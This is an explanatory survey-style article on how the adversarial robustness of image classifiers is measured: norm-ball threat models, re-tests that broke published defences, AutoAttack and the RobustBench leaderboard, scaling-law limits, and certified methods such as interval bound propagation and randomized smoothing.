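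The two claims that survived the re-test were for low accuracy under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 47%, slightly above its published figure, and cascade adversarial training, a related method, scored one point below its own. Both teams had tested their models with strong iterative attacks before publishing. The 47% is still only an upper bound on the model's robustness, but it held up against outsiders who had just broken most of the competing defences.

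Because the defences shared a budget, they could also be compared with each other. Thermometer encoding had seemed to raise the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from about 50% to 80%. Under the stronger attack, the combination was 30% accurate, so adding the encoding had made the network worse. This was probably because the encoding's designers had trained the network against their own weaker attack.

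### Warning signs that a budget makes testable

Some of these failures were visible in the original papers. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a good result comes from a weak attack rather than a robust model. Two of them follow from having a budget. Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so a larger budget should make an attack succeed more often. With no limit, an attack should succeed every time, because it can replace the image with a different one. Defense-GAN's own evaluation failed this second test, since an attack with no limit on L2 distance caused errors on only 30% of images for the most vulnerable model and under 5% for the strongest.

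The remaining signs come from comparing attacks within the same ball. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step. Random sampling, even of 100,000 points, shouldn't find errors that a gradient attack misses. An attacker who can see the model should do at least as well as one who can't. Thermometer encoding failed this last check. The original paper reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but 67% under adversarial images made on a different network. A white-box attacker can use those images too, so the paper's own results showed that white-box accuracy was at most 67%.

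These checks can expose a weak attack, but passing them doesn't show that an attack is strong, and researchers can misread the results. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence built from many small classifiers and an error-correcting code. The defence's developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5, where an attacker can turn every image grey and so limit any ten-class model to about 10%. They cited the fall in accuracy as epsilon grew as crucial evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. But an unnecessary series of logarithms had made the gradient numerically unstable. After Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms and used a better attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031 fell from the reported 57% to under 5%.

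A similar check is possible for other norms when there is evidence about what people see. Another paper in the same re-test claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST against changes to 55 pixels. Earlier work had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit, so Tramèr and colleagues thought the claim improbable before they attacked it. Their attack had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for a network with no defence.

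### What counts as breaking a claim

The guide by Carlini and colleagues turned this practice into rules in 2019. They argue for always stating a threat model because, without one, a robustness claim is often either impossible or trivial to falsify. A defender who says only that a model resists "small" changes can dismiss any successful attack as too large, while a claim with no limit at all can be refuted with a grey square. Specifying a norm and an epsilon prevents both problems, even in research unrelated to security.

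An attacker re-testing a defence must stay within the defence's stated limit, which protects the defender from being refuted on a claim they didn't make. For instance, Athalye and colleagues mention earlier evidence that training on L-infinity attacks gives only limited robustness under other measures of distance. This is relevant to the model of Mądry and colleagues, but it doesn't refute the model's L-infinity result, the only one the 47% concerns. A defender could exploit this rule by choosing a limit so narrow that the claim is hard to refute but useless. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to justify any Lp limit, and to test rotations, noise and other changes if they present a defence as general.

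"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" states that there is no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included that scenario in a 2017 study to show that some defences failed even then, and the guide records their regret at not making this purpose explicit. An evaluation should instead use adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence after its details are final. If a later attack reduces a claimed 99% accuracy under attack to 80%, every subsequent paper should cite 80%.

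Checking a claim also requires access to the model. Only four of the nine ICLR defences had complete source code when Athalye and colleagues wrote, and the team spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for both the code and the trained model. Access had improved by 2020, when the code for all thirteen defences in the later re-test was either public or supplied on request.

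The guide includes a long checklist and warns readers not to apply it mechanically, since a useless defence could probably pass every item. It also estimates that researchers post one paper re-evaluating older defences for every ten that propose new ones. One such paper can cover a dozen defences, so the ratio doesn't show how many claims went unchecked, but it suggests that far more effort went into making claims than testing them.

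### Thirteen more defences

Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defence papers with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, when they wrote. In their own sample, though, they describe three of the thirteen papers as having no explicit analysis of adaptive attacks. They selected peer-reviewed defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS that illustrated different ideas, and they reported the results for every defence they selected. They tested each one in the Lp norm used in its original robustness claim.

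They circumvented all thirteen. The size of the drop varied a good deal, as these CIFAR-10 results under L-infinity limits show.

| Defence | Budget | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble diversity | 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 8/255 | 50% | 32% |
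| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 8/255 | 55% | 37% |

k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, and its designers chose it precisely because it ruins the gradient. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Neither defence helped an adversarially trained network. The same network design reaches over 40% with adversarial training alone, so ME-Net's 32% was a step backwards.

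The re-test of ensemble diversity, a defence that trains several networks to disagree with one another, shows how much an evaluation can miss even within the stated bound. The permitted change stayed at 0.01 throughout. The main attacks in the original evaluation ran for ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps reduced it to 10%. With three attempts at each image, accuracy fell to 7%. The team then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This reduced accuracy to 5%, and repeating the attack reduced it to zero.

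No step in that sequence required a new invention, so Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical". Authors often reused an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence without adjusting it to their own. Others combined so many objectives in one attack that it achieved none of them well, or tried several nearly identical attacks.

The designers of asymmetrical adversarial training overestimated its robustness, even though the re-testers thought they "seemed to have done everything right". Their defence has a separate detector for each class. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a class and that class's detector then accepts or rejects the image, so an attacker has to fool only the classifier and one detector. The designers' own attack also raised the scores of other detectors, which wasted part of the permitted change. An attack aimed at one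 class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to wrongly reject 5% of clean images. More steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. The re-testers thought a much larger drop was unlikely, but conceded that without a proof their figure was empirical too.

Before publishing, the team sent its results to the researchers behind every defence. All but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining group had not answered the first message. Such agreement would have been unlikely if the two sides had first had to settle how much distortion was fair.

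### How much credit belongs to the ball

These re-tests are the best evidence that the convention sharpened evaluation. Researchers made precise claims, others showed that many were wrong, and most of the original researchers agreed. But seven of the nine methods in the first re-test and all thirteen in the second had passed peer review at leading conferences with inflated results. Stating a norm ball evidently did not make authors search it well, or make reviewers notice when they hadn't. The two samples differ too much to show a trend, and the second was not meant to be representative. The re-testers were also a small group. Carlini worked on both re-tests and the guide, and Mądry, whose model came out best in 2018, worked on the guide and the second re-test. Public code and the defenders' own acknowledgements make this less of a worry.

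Mixup inference, one of the thirteen defences, shows how much measured robustness can depend on the attack when the ball stays the same. The defence blends each image with others before classifying it. For a ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the paper proposing it reported 63.4% accuracy against an attacker who didn't know about the blending, and roughly 57% against the paper's own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of their attack and got 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the underlying network without blending. Almost all of the defence's apparent benefit therefore came from weak attacks. As in the NIPS 2017 contest, specifying a ball without white-box, adaptive testing gave a very misleading figure.

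Refuting a defence doesn't always require a fixed epsilon. One of the thirteen was a detector for adversarial audio, which compares a speech recognizer's transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. The re-testers set no budget and measured the smallest change an attack needed. The median was 46 steps on a scale of 65,536, against 41 without the detector, so the detector added very little. Carlini and Wagner used distances similarly against defensive distillation in 2016. Like tests with a fixed ball, these tests rely on an agreed way to measure the size of a change. Fixing epsilon as well gives a single accuracy figure, which is easier to compare across papers and to contradict.

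Testing a defence against an adaptive attacker with no limit on perturbation size is no use, because such an attacker beats every model. The norm, and usually the budget, determined which attacks counted, so disputes about a defence could be settled. White-box, adaptive attacks within those limits then lowered the reported robustness figures. On this evidence, the norm ball made claims checkable but did little to make the original figures accurate.

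Re-testing can also take too much computation. One version of ME-Net, combined with adversarial training, would have taken about ten years of processor time to train, so Tramèr and colleagues did not attack it. They did not try further attacks on Mixup inference for the same reason. Re-testing also takes skilled labour. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks need tuning by hand and cannot be automated, which is a problem for any ranking that relies on a standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

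## Leaderboards: progress at one fixed budget

Croce and Hein automated much of the testing in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-Free Attacks* (2020). Their tool, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in a fixed order, with the same settings for every model. Croce and colleagues, who built the RobustBench leaderboard around it, list them as follows:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
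2. The same attack with a different loss, the "difference of logits ratio".
3. FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image.
4. Square Attack, which sees only the model's outputs and needs no gradients.

The second loss is a ratio, meant for networks that give very confident answers. If the correct class gets almost all the probability, the cross-entropy hardly changes when the image does, so its gradient vanishes. The ratio instead uses the network's raw scores (logits). It divides the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the network look certain but leaves the ratio at 0.5, so the attack still has a gradient to follow.

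Each attack runs only on the images the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones, so the final score counts the images on which every attack failed. In the documentation for their code, Croce and colleagues demonstrate the first two attacks on 50 images. The model classified 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack fooled it on 19 of those and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left 26 of the 50 correct, or 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack.

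Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test more than 50 published models. In almost every case, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Testing on this scale was possible because no one had to study each defence first.

One RobustBench entry gives a rough idea of how close AutoAttack can get to the true worst case. The model provably classifies 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly everywhere in the 8/255 ball, and AutoAttack's upper bound is 32.64%. AutoAttack therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 40 of the 10,000 images. The model is small and was trained for certification, so the bound may be looser for the larger networks at the top of the list.

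### Which defences RobustBench admits

Because adaptive attacks need tuning by hand, Croce and colleagues restrict the leaderboard to models for which they think a standard attack is reliable. A model must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are not zero in general, which excludes defences that round or quantize the image.
- It gives the same output every time for the same input, which excludes randomized defences.
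- It does not run an optimization procedure while classifying, because attackers would find it very hard or expensive to compute gradients through one.

Many of the defences that failed re-tests in 2018 and 2020 would break one of these rules. Croce and colleagues say that such defences often just mask gradients. They admit that the rules may bias the leaderboard, and promise to relax them if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded types. For now, the top entries are variants of adversarial training, and the rules would exclude a randomized defence even if it were robust.

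The organizers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on submitted scores. They also invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and a separate "best known" column lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found. An earlier site, RobustML, depended entirely on outside evaluations, which arrived too rarely to keep it up to date. AutoAttack also flags its own results when they may be unreliable.

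The two columns differ by more than 0.2 percentage points for only five of the 98 defended models on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity list, as it stood on 2 April 2026. (Other models may have no lower figure because nobody has tried an adaptive attack on them.) All five have an unusual component or combine several networks:

| Model on RobustBench | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known accuracy |
|---|---|---|
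| MeanSparse, added to the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, added to the fourth-ranked network | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, added to a 2021 network | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 70.08% | 69.71% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% |

In the first three cases, an add-on seemed to improve an existing robust network. The underlying networks score 73.71%, 71.07% and 66.56% without the add-ons, so each add-on made its network less robust, as thermometer encoding had done in 2018. AutoAttack flagged the Neural ODE model but neither version of MeanSparse. Without outside testers, MeanSparse would rank first with 75.28%.

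RobustBench also separately ranks models on common corruptions, such as fog, which involve no attacker. A model's score is its average accuracy over types and levels of corruption. The best CIFAR-10 entries in an August 2025 copy of the ranking score 92.78%, about 19 points above the best L-infinity result. In the organizers' documentation, Croce and colleagues test four models on 1,000 images with the heaviest fog. The ordinary network scores 74.4%, while the three trained for L-infinity robustness score between 22.0% and 38.8%. They add that adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions.

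### The record from 2018 to 2024

The table shows how the best result at 8/255 has risen, using each entry's best known accuracy on RobustBench. WideResNet is a family of image networks, and the two numbers in a model's name give its depth and width.

| Published | Main idea | WideResNet | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Added training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | None |
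| ICML 2019 | Pre-training on other images | 28-10 | 87.11% | 54.92% | Yes |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Unlabelled images | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Yes |
| October 2020 | Larger network and tuned training | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Yes |
| March 2021 | Better data augmentation | 70-16 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Yes |
| ICML 2023 | Better image generators | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic |
| BMVC 2023 | Changes to the architecture | 70-16, modified | 93.27% | 71.07% | 50 million synthetic |
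| ICML 2024 | Scaling laws | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic |

The list has no entries from 2025 or 2026, and *VanillaBench* (July 2026) also dates the newest model to 2024. Such leaderboards depend partly on submissions, so a better model may exist that is not listed.

RobustBench doesn't record how much computation each model took to train. The 2024 model took more than 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps of training, by its designers' estimate. The leaderboard's "extra data" column is also easy to misread. The last three models in the table are marked "no", although the 2024 model trained on 300 million generated images, about 6,000 times as many as the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

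Several years of stronger attacks inside the same ball have lowered the 2018 model's measured accuracy by less than two points, from the 45.8% its designers originally reported to 44.04%.

### The cost on unaltered images

Clean accuracy has risen from 87.14% to 93.68% along with robust accuracy. It is still below what ordinary training achieves, but the gap depends on which ordinary model is the baseline. RobustBench's own undefended network scores 94.78%, only 1.1 points above the 2024 model. *VanillaBench* uses the best ordinary classifier in its records, which scores 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 5.8 points above the 2024 model.

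*VanillaBench* makes such comparisons for all 186 robust models on four RobustBench lists. These are the averages, in percentages and percentage points:

| List | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 87.49 | 53.44 | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 91.79 | 76.36 | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 66.61 | 32.12 | 29.47 | 17.47 |
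| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 73.12 | 46.69 | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column is the fairer estimate of how much accuracy robust training loses, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or much more training data. It is still approximate. For 94 of the 184 matched models, no published figure existed for the exact architecture, so *VanillaBench* used a related one. On CIFAR-100, the average gap falls from 17.47 to 13.96 points when only exact matches count.

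*VanillaBench* reports accuracy inconsistently. One chart caption gives a robust accuracy range of 27–64% for the CIFAR-10 L-infinity models, but the text describes a model with 75.28%. Another caption gives 64% as the upper limit on these models' clean accuracy, but their average is 87.49%. The captions are probably wrong, because RobustBench's figures agree with the text and tables. The 75.28% is MeanSparse's AutoAttack score, which an adaptive attack lowered to 73.10%.

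A designer can also give up some robustness for clean accuracy. One entry that mixes a robust network with an ordinary one has 95.23% clean accuracy and 68.06% robust accuracy. Compared with the 2024 record, its clean accuracy is about 1.5 points higher and its robust accuracy is more than 5.5 points lower. It ranks eighth by robust accuracy, though someone who expects few attacks might prefer it.

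### Scaling laws and a plateau near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set that year's record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked why CIFAR-10, a "toy" dataset by current standards, was still unsolved, and whether more computation would solve it.

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of the image generators, with FID scores ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. FID measures how much a set of generated images differs statistically from real ones, and zero is ideal. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack made each training step take about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

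They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and its number of training images D. Written slightly more simply than in the paper, it is:

L = A / N^α + B(1 + FID)^ζ / D^β + E(1 + FID)^ε

The exponent ε here is a fitted constant unrelated to the perturbation budget. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third doesn't shrink with either. With perfect synthetic images (an FID of zero) and unlimited N and D, only the constant E remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted that loss into an accuracy ceiling of about 90%.

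A simpler version of the analysis showed how to divide computation between a larger network and more images. With good synthetic images, the best network size grew as computation to the power 0.56 and the best dataset size as computation to the 0.43. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 3.6 times as large and the best dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst generator, the exponents were 0.73 and 0.27, so most of the extra computation should go into the network.

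Earlier record holders had not followed these proportions. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the robustness of the 2023 record with 20% less training computation and 70% less computation per classified image. With that record's training budget, a network a third of the size scored one point higher. With a larger budget, they reached 73.71% robust accuracy, which they round to 74%.

The same formula predicts that further scaling will bring little improvement. Reaching human performance would take an estimated 10^30 FLOPs, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. That is about a billion times what the record model needed, or roughly 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 2024-era AI chips.

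The 10^30 figure is a very long extrapolation. The curve was fitted to models trained with at most a tiny fraction of that computation, and small errors in its exponents would change the figure enormously. It also describes only one family of networks and one training method. The team expect better generators, algorithms and architectures to help, and a new method could have a different curve with a different ceiling. The safest conclusion is that scaling up the current method is a poor way to gain many more points.

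### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues also considered whether 100% was the right target. They asked raters to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images, out of 10,000, on which AutoAttack had found errors. The raters judged 727 invalid because the original label, "horse" in one case, no longer fitted the picture. The team estimate that human accuracy on AutoAttack's images is around 90%, about the same as the ceiling from the scaling law.

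The 727 images make up 7.3% of the test set. If people classified every other attacked image correctly, their accuracy would be 92.7%, so "around 90%" is a round figure that allows for further mistakes. Bartoldson and colleagues call the study small-scale, and the fourth rater was GPT-4, an AI model. A handful of raters can easily disagree about blurry images of 32 by 32 pixels, and a larger panel might have counted well above or below 727 invalid images.

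The method could also make people look more robust than they are. AutoAttack searched for images that would fool the network, not the raters, and an attack aimed at human vision might find more images in the same balls that people misread. The human figure is therefore an upper bound, as accuracy under a transfer attack is. It is not directly comparable with the network's 73.71%, which comes from an attack on the network itself.

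An invalid image also doesn't prove that the network is robust on the original picture, because the ball may contain another image that still looks like a horse but that the network misclassifies. Removing the 727 pictures from the test would raise the model's score to 79.5% (7,371 of 9,273), but an attack restricted to valid images might lower it again.

Even so, the study weakens one of RobustBench's reasons for its budget, which is that the true label should stay the same everywhere in the ball. The problem may get worse as defences improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that adversarial images fool people more easily if the attacked network is robust. A pattern that means nothing to people can fool a weak network, but fooling a robust one may require adding something people recognise, such as part of a deer.

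The similarity between the two 90% figures suggests a limit, but doesn't prove that networks can't exceed it. The benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the original label. A network could in principle score above 90% by answering "horse" for every picture in the ball around a horse image, including those that people call a deer, provided that ball doesn't overlap the ball around a real deer image. Bartoldson and colleagues propose restricting the attack to valid images. This would need a reliable test of validity, which an Lp norm was supposed to make unnecessary.

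Lorenz and colleagues object to the 8/255 budget for a different reason: the images AutoAttack produces at this size are easy to detect, so a system could reject many of them before classifying anything. A low robust accuracy would then overstate the danger. However, AutoAttack makes no attempt to avoid detection, and a white-box attacker would look for images that got past both the detector and the classifier. Tramèr and colleagues broke several defences with detectors this way.

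The reply is convincing for a worst-case claim, but it doesn't show that the detector is useless. If rejecting an attacked image counts as a success, adding a detector can only reduce the attacker's options, though it also rejects some harmless images. Only an adaptive attack on the classifier and detector together can measure how much the detector helps. The objection is also fair if someone uses a RobustBench score to predict how well a system will withstand people who download AutoAttack and run it unchanged.

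### Ranking models without choosing a budget

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the single budget with a robustness curve. They estimate the curve with attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. Biggio, one of the co-authors, had already plotted results over a range of budgets in his 2013 paper on malicious PDF files.

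No single attack finds the smallest change on every image, so the team combine several. They build the combination step by step, each time adding whichever attack, or longer run of an attack, most improves the estimated curve per extra forward or backward pass through the network. They stop at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes. They chose the combinations on 17 robust models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The number of passes AutoAttack uses varies with the model, because it stops attacking an image once it finds an error. On the 13 test models under L-infinity, it ranged from 192 for a model with no robustness to 6,691 for one with 67.8% robustness.

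At the usual budgets, the largest combination compared with AutoAttack as follows:

| Norm | Models on which it did at least as well as AutoAttack | Average difference in measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| L2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| L-infinity | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower accuracy under attack means a stronger attack. AutoAttack remains slightly stronger in L-infinity, the setting of the best-known leaderboard, and the new attacks give no reason to think the accuracies it reports there are much too high. In L2 it can overestimate robustness by more. It left one ImageNet model with 20.3% accuracy, while the new combination of attacks left 15.5%.

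The stronger criticism is that the rankings change with the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under L2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 models moved at least five places somewhere in that range, and under L-infinity on ImageNet, all ten moved at least two. Some movement is inevitable, because a ranking at a tiny budget is almost a ranking by clean accuracy, and at a huge budget nearly every model's accuracy is close to zero.

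One proposal ranks models by the area under the curve instead. It divides each model's area by that of an imaginary best model, which has, for every image, the largest distance that any real model in the group achieved. The result, the Defense Optimality Index, is 100% for a model that is the most robust on every image. Under L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the top model has an index of 87.7%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 66.5%, behind two models with 67.8% each, whose indices are only 83.8% and 83.7%. The 1.3-point accuracy gap is 13 images out of 1,000, so the fixed budget barely separates the three models, while the index puts the top model about 4 points ahead.

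Using the area avoids choosing one budget, but it gives weight to budgets that hardly anyone would choose, because the calculation continues until even the imaginary best model fails on every image. If raters already reject hundreds of attacked pictures at 8/255, more of the pictures at larger budgets are probably invalid, and a model gets credit for resisting those too. The index also depends on which models are in the group, so adding one can change every model's score. Unlike AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square Attack, the collection contains only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients.

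A curve still covers only one norm. The model that came first under L-infinity ranked 13th of 20 under L0, 14th under L1 and 16th under L2. The two models with 67.8% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 have only about 10% and 11% accuracy under AutoAttack with an L1 budget of 12. RobustBench has no L1 or L0 ranking that would show this.

### What a gain of a few points measures

One percentage point on CIFAR-10 is 100 test images. As an estimate of accuracy on new images of the same kind, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way from chance alone. The 2023 increase from 70.69% to 71.07% was 38 images, too few to show much about which model is better. The 2024 increase to 73.71% was another 264 images, which is harder to attribute to chance.

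Larger gains can come from better training methods, more data or bigger networks, and we can roughly separate these effects using the entries on RobustBench. Among models with the same WideResNet-34-10 design as the 2018 baseline and no extra or synthetic images listed, the best result rose from 44.04% in 2018 to 56.17% in 2020 and 58.04% in 2022, which no later entry of this kind has beaten. Better training methods therefore account for about 14 of the 30 points gained since 2018, and most of those 14 came by 2020.

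Additional images account for much of the rest. In October 2020, one team's large network scored 65.87% when trained with them and 57.14% without. Larger networks also help, particularly with enough training images. The latest three-point gain combined a larger network with six times as many synthetic images as the 2023 models used. It is real progress at 8/255, but it mainly shows that its designers had more computation and used it more efficiently. Nobody has reported how many of the images that were newly classified correctly still looked like their labels after the attack.

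## Proofs: certificates and conflicts between norms

Any accuracy reported on RobustBench can fall when someone finds a better attack. A proof guarantees an accuracy that no later attack can lower, but it requires an exact definition of the permitted changes. Nobody can prove anything about "every change that people wouldn't notice", because no formula defines those changes. A norm ball has a formula, which is one of the best reasons for using it.

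A program that looks for such proofs is called a certifier. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, describe two properties it can have. A sound certifier never approves an image if some permitted change would alter the network's answer. A complete certifier also settles every case, so it rejects an image only when it has found an adversarial example. An incomplete certifier may reject an image just because it couldn't find a proof. A certificate shows only that the answer stays the same throughout the ball, so the answer must also be correct for the image to count towards certified accuracy.

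### Why exact verification is hard

Many image networks consist of layers of weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If the input to every ReLU kept the same sign, the network would reduce to a single linear formula, and finding the worst change would be as easy as it was for the three-input classifier at the start. But changing the image can change some of those signs. With 50 ReLUs whose inputs could have either sign, there are up to 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, and an exact certifier may have to rule out a large share of them.

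The problem is NP-hard in general, but good solvers can skip many combinations, which is how Tjeng and colleagues got an exact figure for their MNIST network. However, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that no exact method had handled networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Mangal and colleagues report that leading methods for certifying an already trained network could need five minutes per image to settle up to 80% of cases, even on a small network.

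NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to certify. Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to certify, and use incomplete certifiers, which are fast but sometimes fail to certify images that are robust.

### Bounding the outputs

One kind of incomplete certifier calculates how far each number inside the network can move when the input moves within the ball. Suppose a tiny network has inputs x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2. Its two hidden units compute a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂, each followed by a ReLU, and its final score is 2b − a + 0.5. A positive score is correct, and the score here is 0.5. For an L-infinity budget of 0.05, the calculation goes as follows:

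1. x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25.
2. Therefore a lies between 0.70 and 0.90, and b between 0.30 and 0.50. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them alone.
3. The score is lowest when b is smallest and a is largest, which gives 0.60 − 0.90 + 0.5 = 0.20.

The lowest possible score is still positive, so the network has a certificate. With a budget of 0.1, the same steps give a lowest score of −0.1, so there is no certificate. The network is still robust at this budget, because its true lowest score is 0.1. The −0.1 bound combines the smallest b, which requires a low x₁, with the largest a, which requires a high x₁, and no single input has both. This method, interval bound propagation, doesn't track such connections, and in a deep network the errors build up from layer to layer.

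Wong and Kolter's 2018 method keeps the connections by treating the whole network as one optimization problem. It needs to approximate only the ReLUs that might switch. Suppose a ReLU's input can range from −1 to 3. Its graph is then a bent line from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) to (3, 3), which the method replaces with the triangle that has those corners. For an input of 1, the real output is 1, but the triangle allows anything from 1 to 1.5.

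The resulting set contains every output the attacker can reach, and usually some unreachable ones. If it contains no wrong answer, the image is safe. The triangle also turns the search for the worst output into a linear program, which standard methods can solve. Solving it exactly for every image would still be slow, so Wong and Kolter used its dual, a companion problem in which any valid solution, even a poor one, gives a correct bound. In the small example, neither ReLU can switch at a budget of 0.1, so the linear program finds the true minimum and certifies the network.

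The bounds are usually loose for networks trained without them, so designers include the bound in the training loss. This makes networks easier to certify but restricts what they can learn. Cohen and colleagues quote Wong's team as admitting, in a follow-up paper, that many weights in these networks typically become exactly zero.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method, randomized smoothing, works without analysing the network's layers. It adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate covers this voting procedure, called the "smoothed classifier", and the underlying network can be any size.

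If there are two classes and the network gives the winning answer on a share p of all noisy copies, the smoothed answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is about 0.64. With more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the runner-up's share.

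When an attacker shifts the image, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, into a region where the network may give wrong answers. The proof assumes only that the network gives the winning answer on 90% of the original cloud. In the worst case, the other 10% all lies on the side the attacker is moving towards, behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The winning share is then Φ(1.28 − shift/σ). With σ = 0.5, it falls to about 75% after a shift of 0.3 and to 50% at 0.64, where the vote is tied. A shift of 0.7 reduces it to 45%, and the answer changes.

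Cohen and colleagues also proved that no better bound is possible from the class probabilities alone. For any shift longer than R, some network has the same probabilities but gives a different smoothed answer. The shifts that Gaussian noise can certify therefore form exactly an L2 ball. This shape follows from the mathematics of the noise, not from human vision or what attackers can do.

### Sampling confidence

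Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower limit on p. They chose the limit so that a certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Over 10,000 test images, that allows up to ten false certificates on average.

The number of samples also affects the radius. If 90% of 100,000 copies give the winning answer, the lower limit on p is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.63, close to the ideal 0.64. If 90% of 1,000 copies do, the radius drops to about 0.55. Even when every copy gives the same answer, a finite sample can't prove that p is 1, so with 100,000 samples and a 0.1% error rate, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ.

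These are some of the results on ImageNet, from a test of 500 images:

| L2 radius | σ | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The paper also lists 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, which is probably an error because the largest certifiable radius for that σ is about 1.9. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls.

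Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. An ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker could force far more abstentions by moving an image, even within its certified radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

### Certified and empirical accuracy at one budget

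At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best RobustBench entry has 73.71% accuracy under attack, about 41 points above the 32.24% certified accuracy of the small model trained for certification. That model's accuracy under attack is barely higher than its certified accuracy, so nearly all of the gap comes from the training and size that make a network's robustness provable. RobustBench doesn't rank models by certified accuracy, so a better certified model may exist elsewhere.

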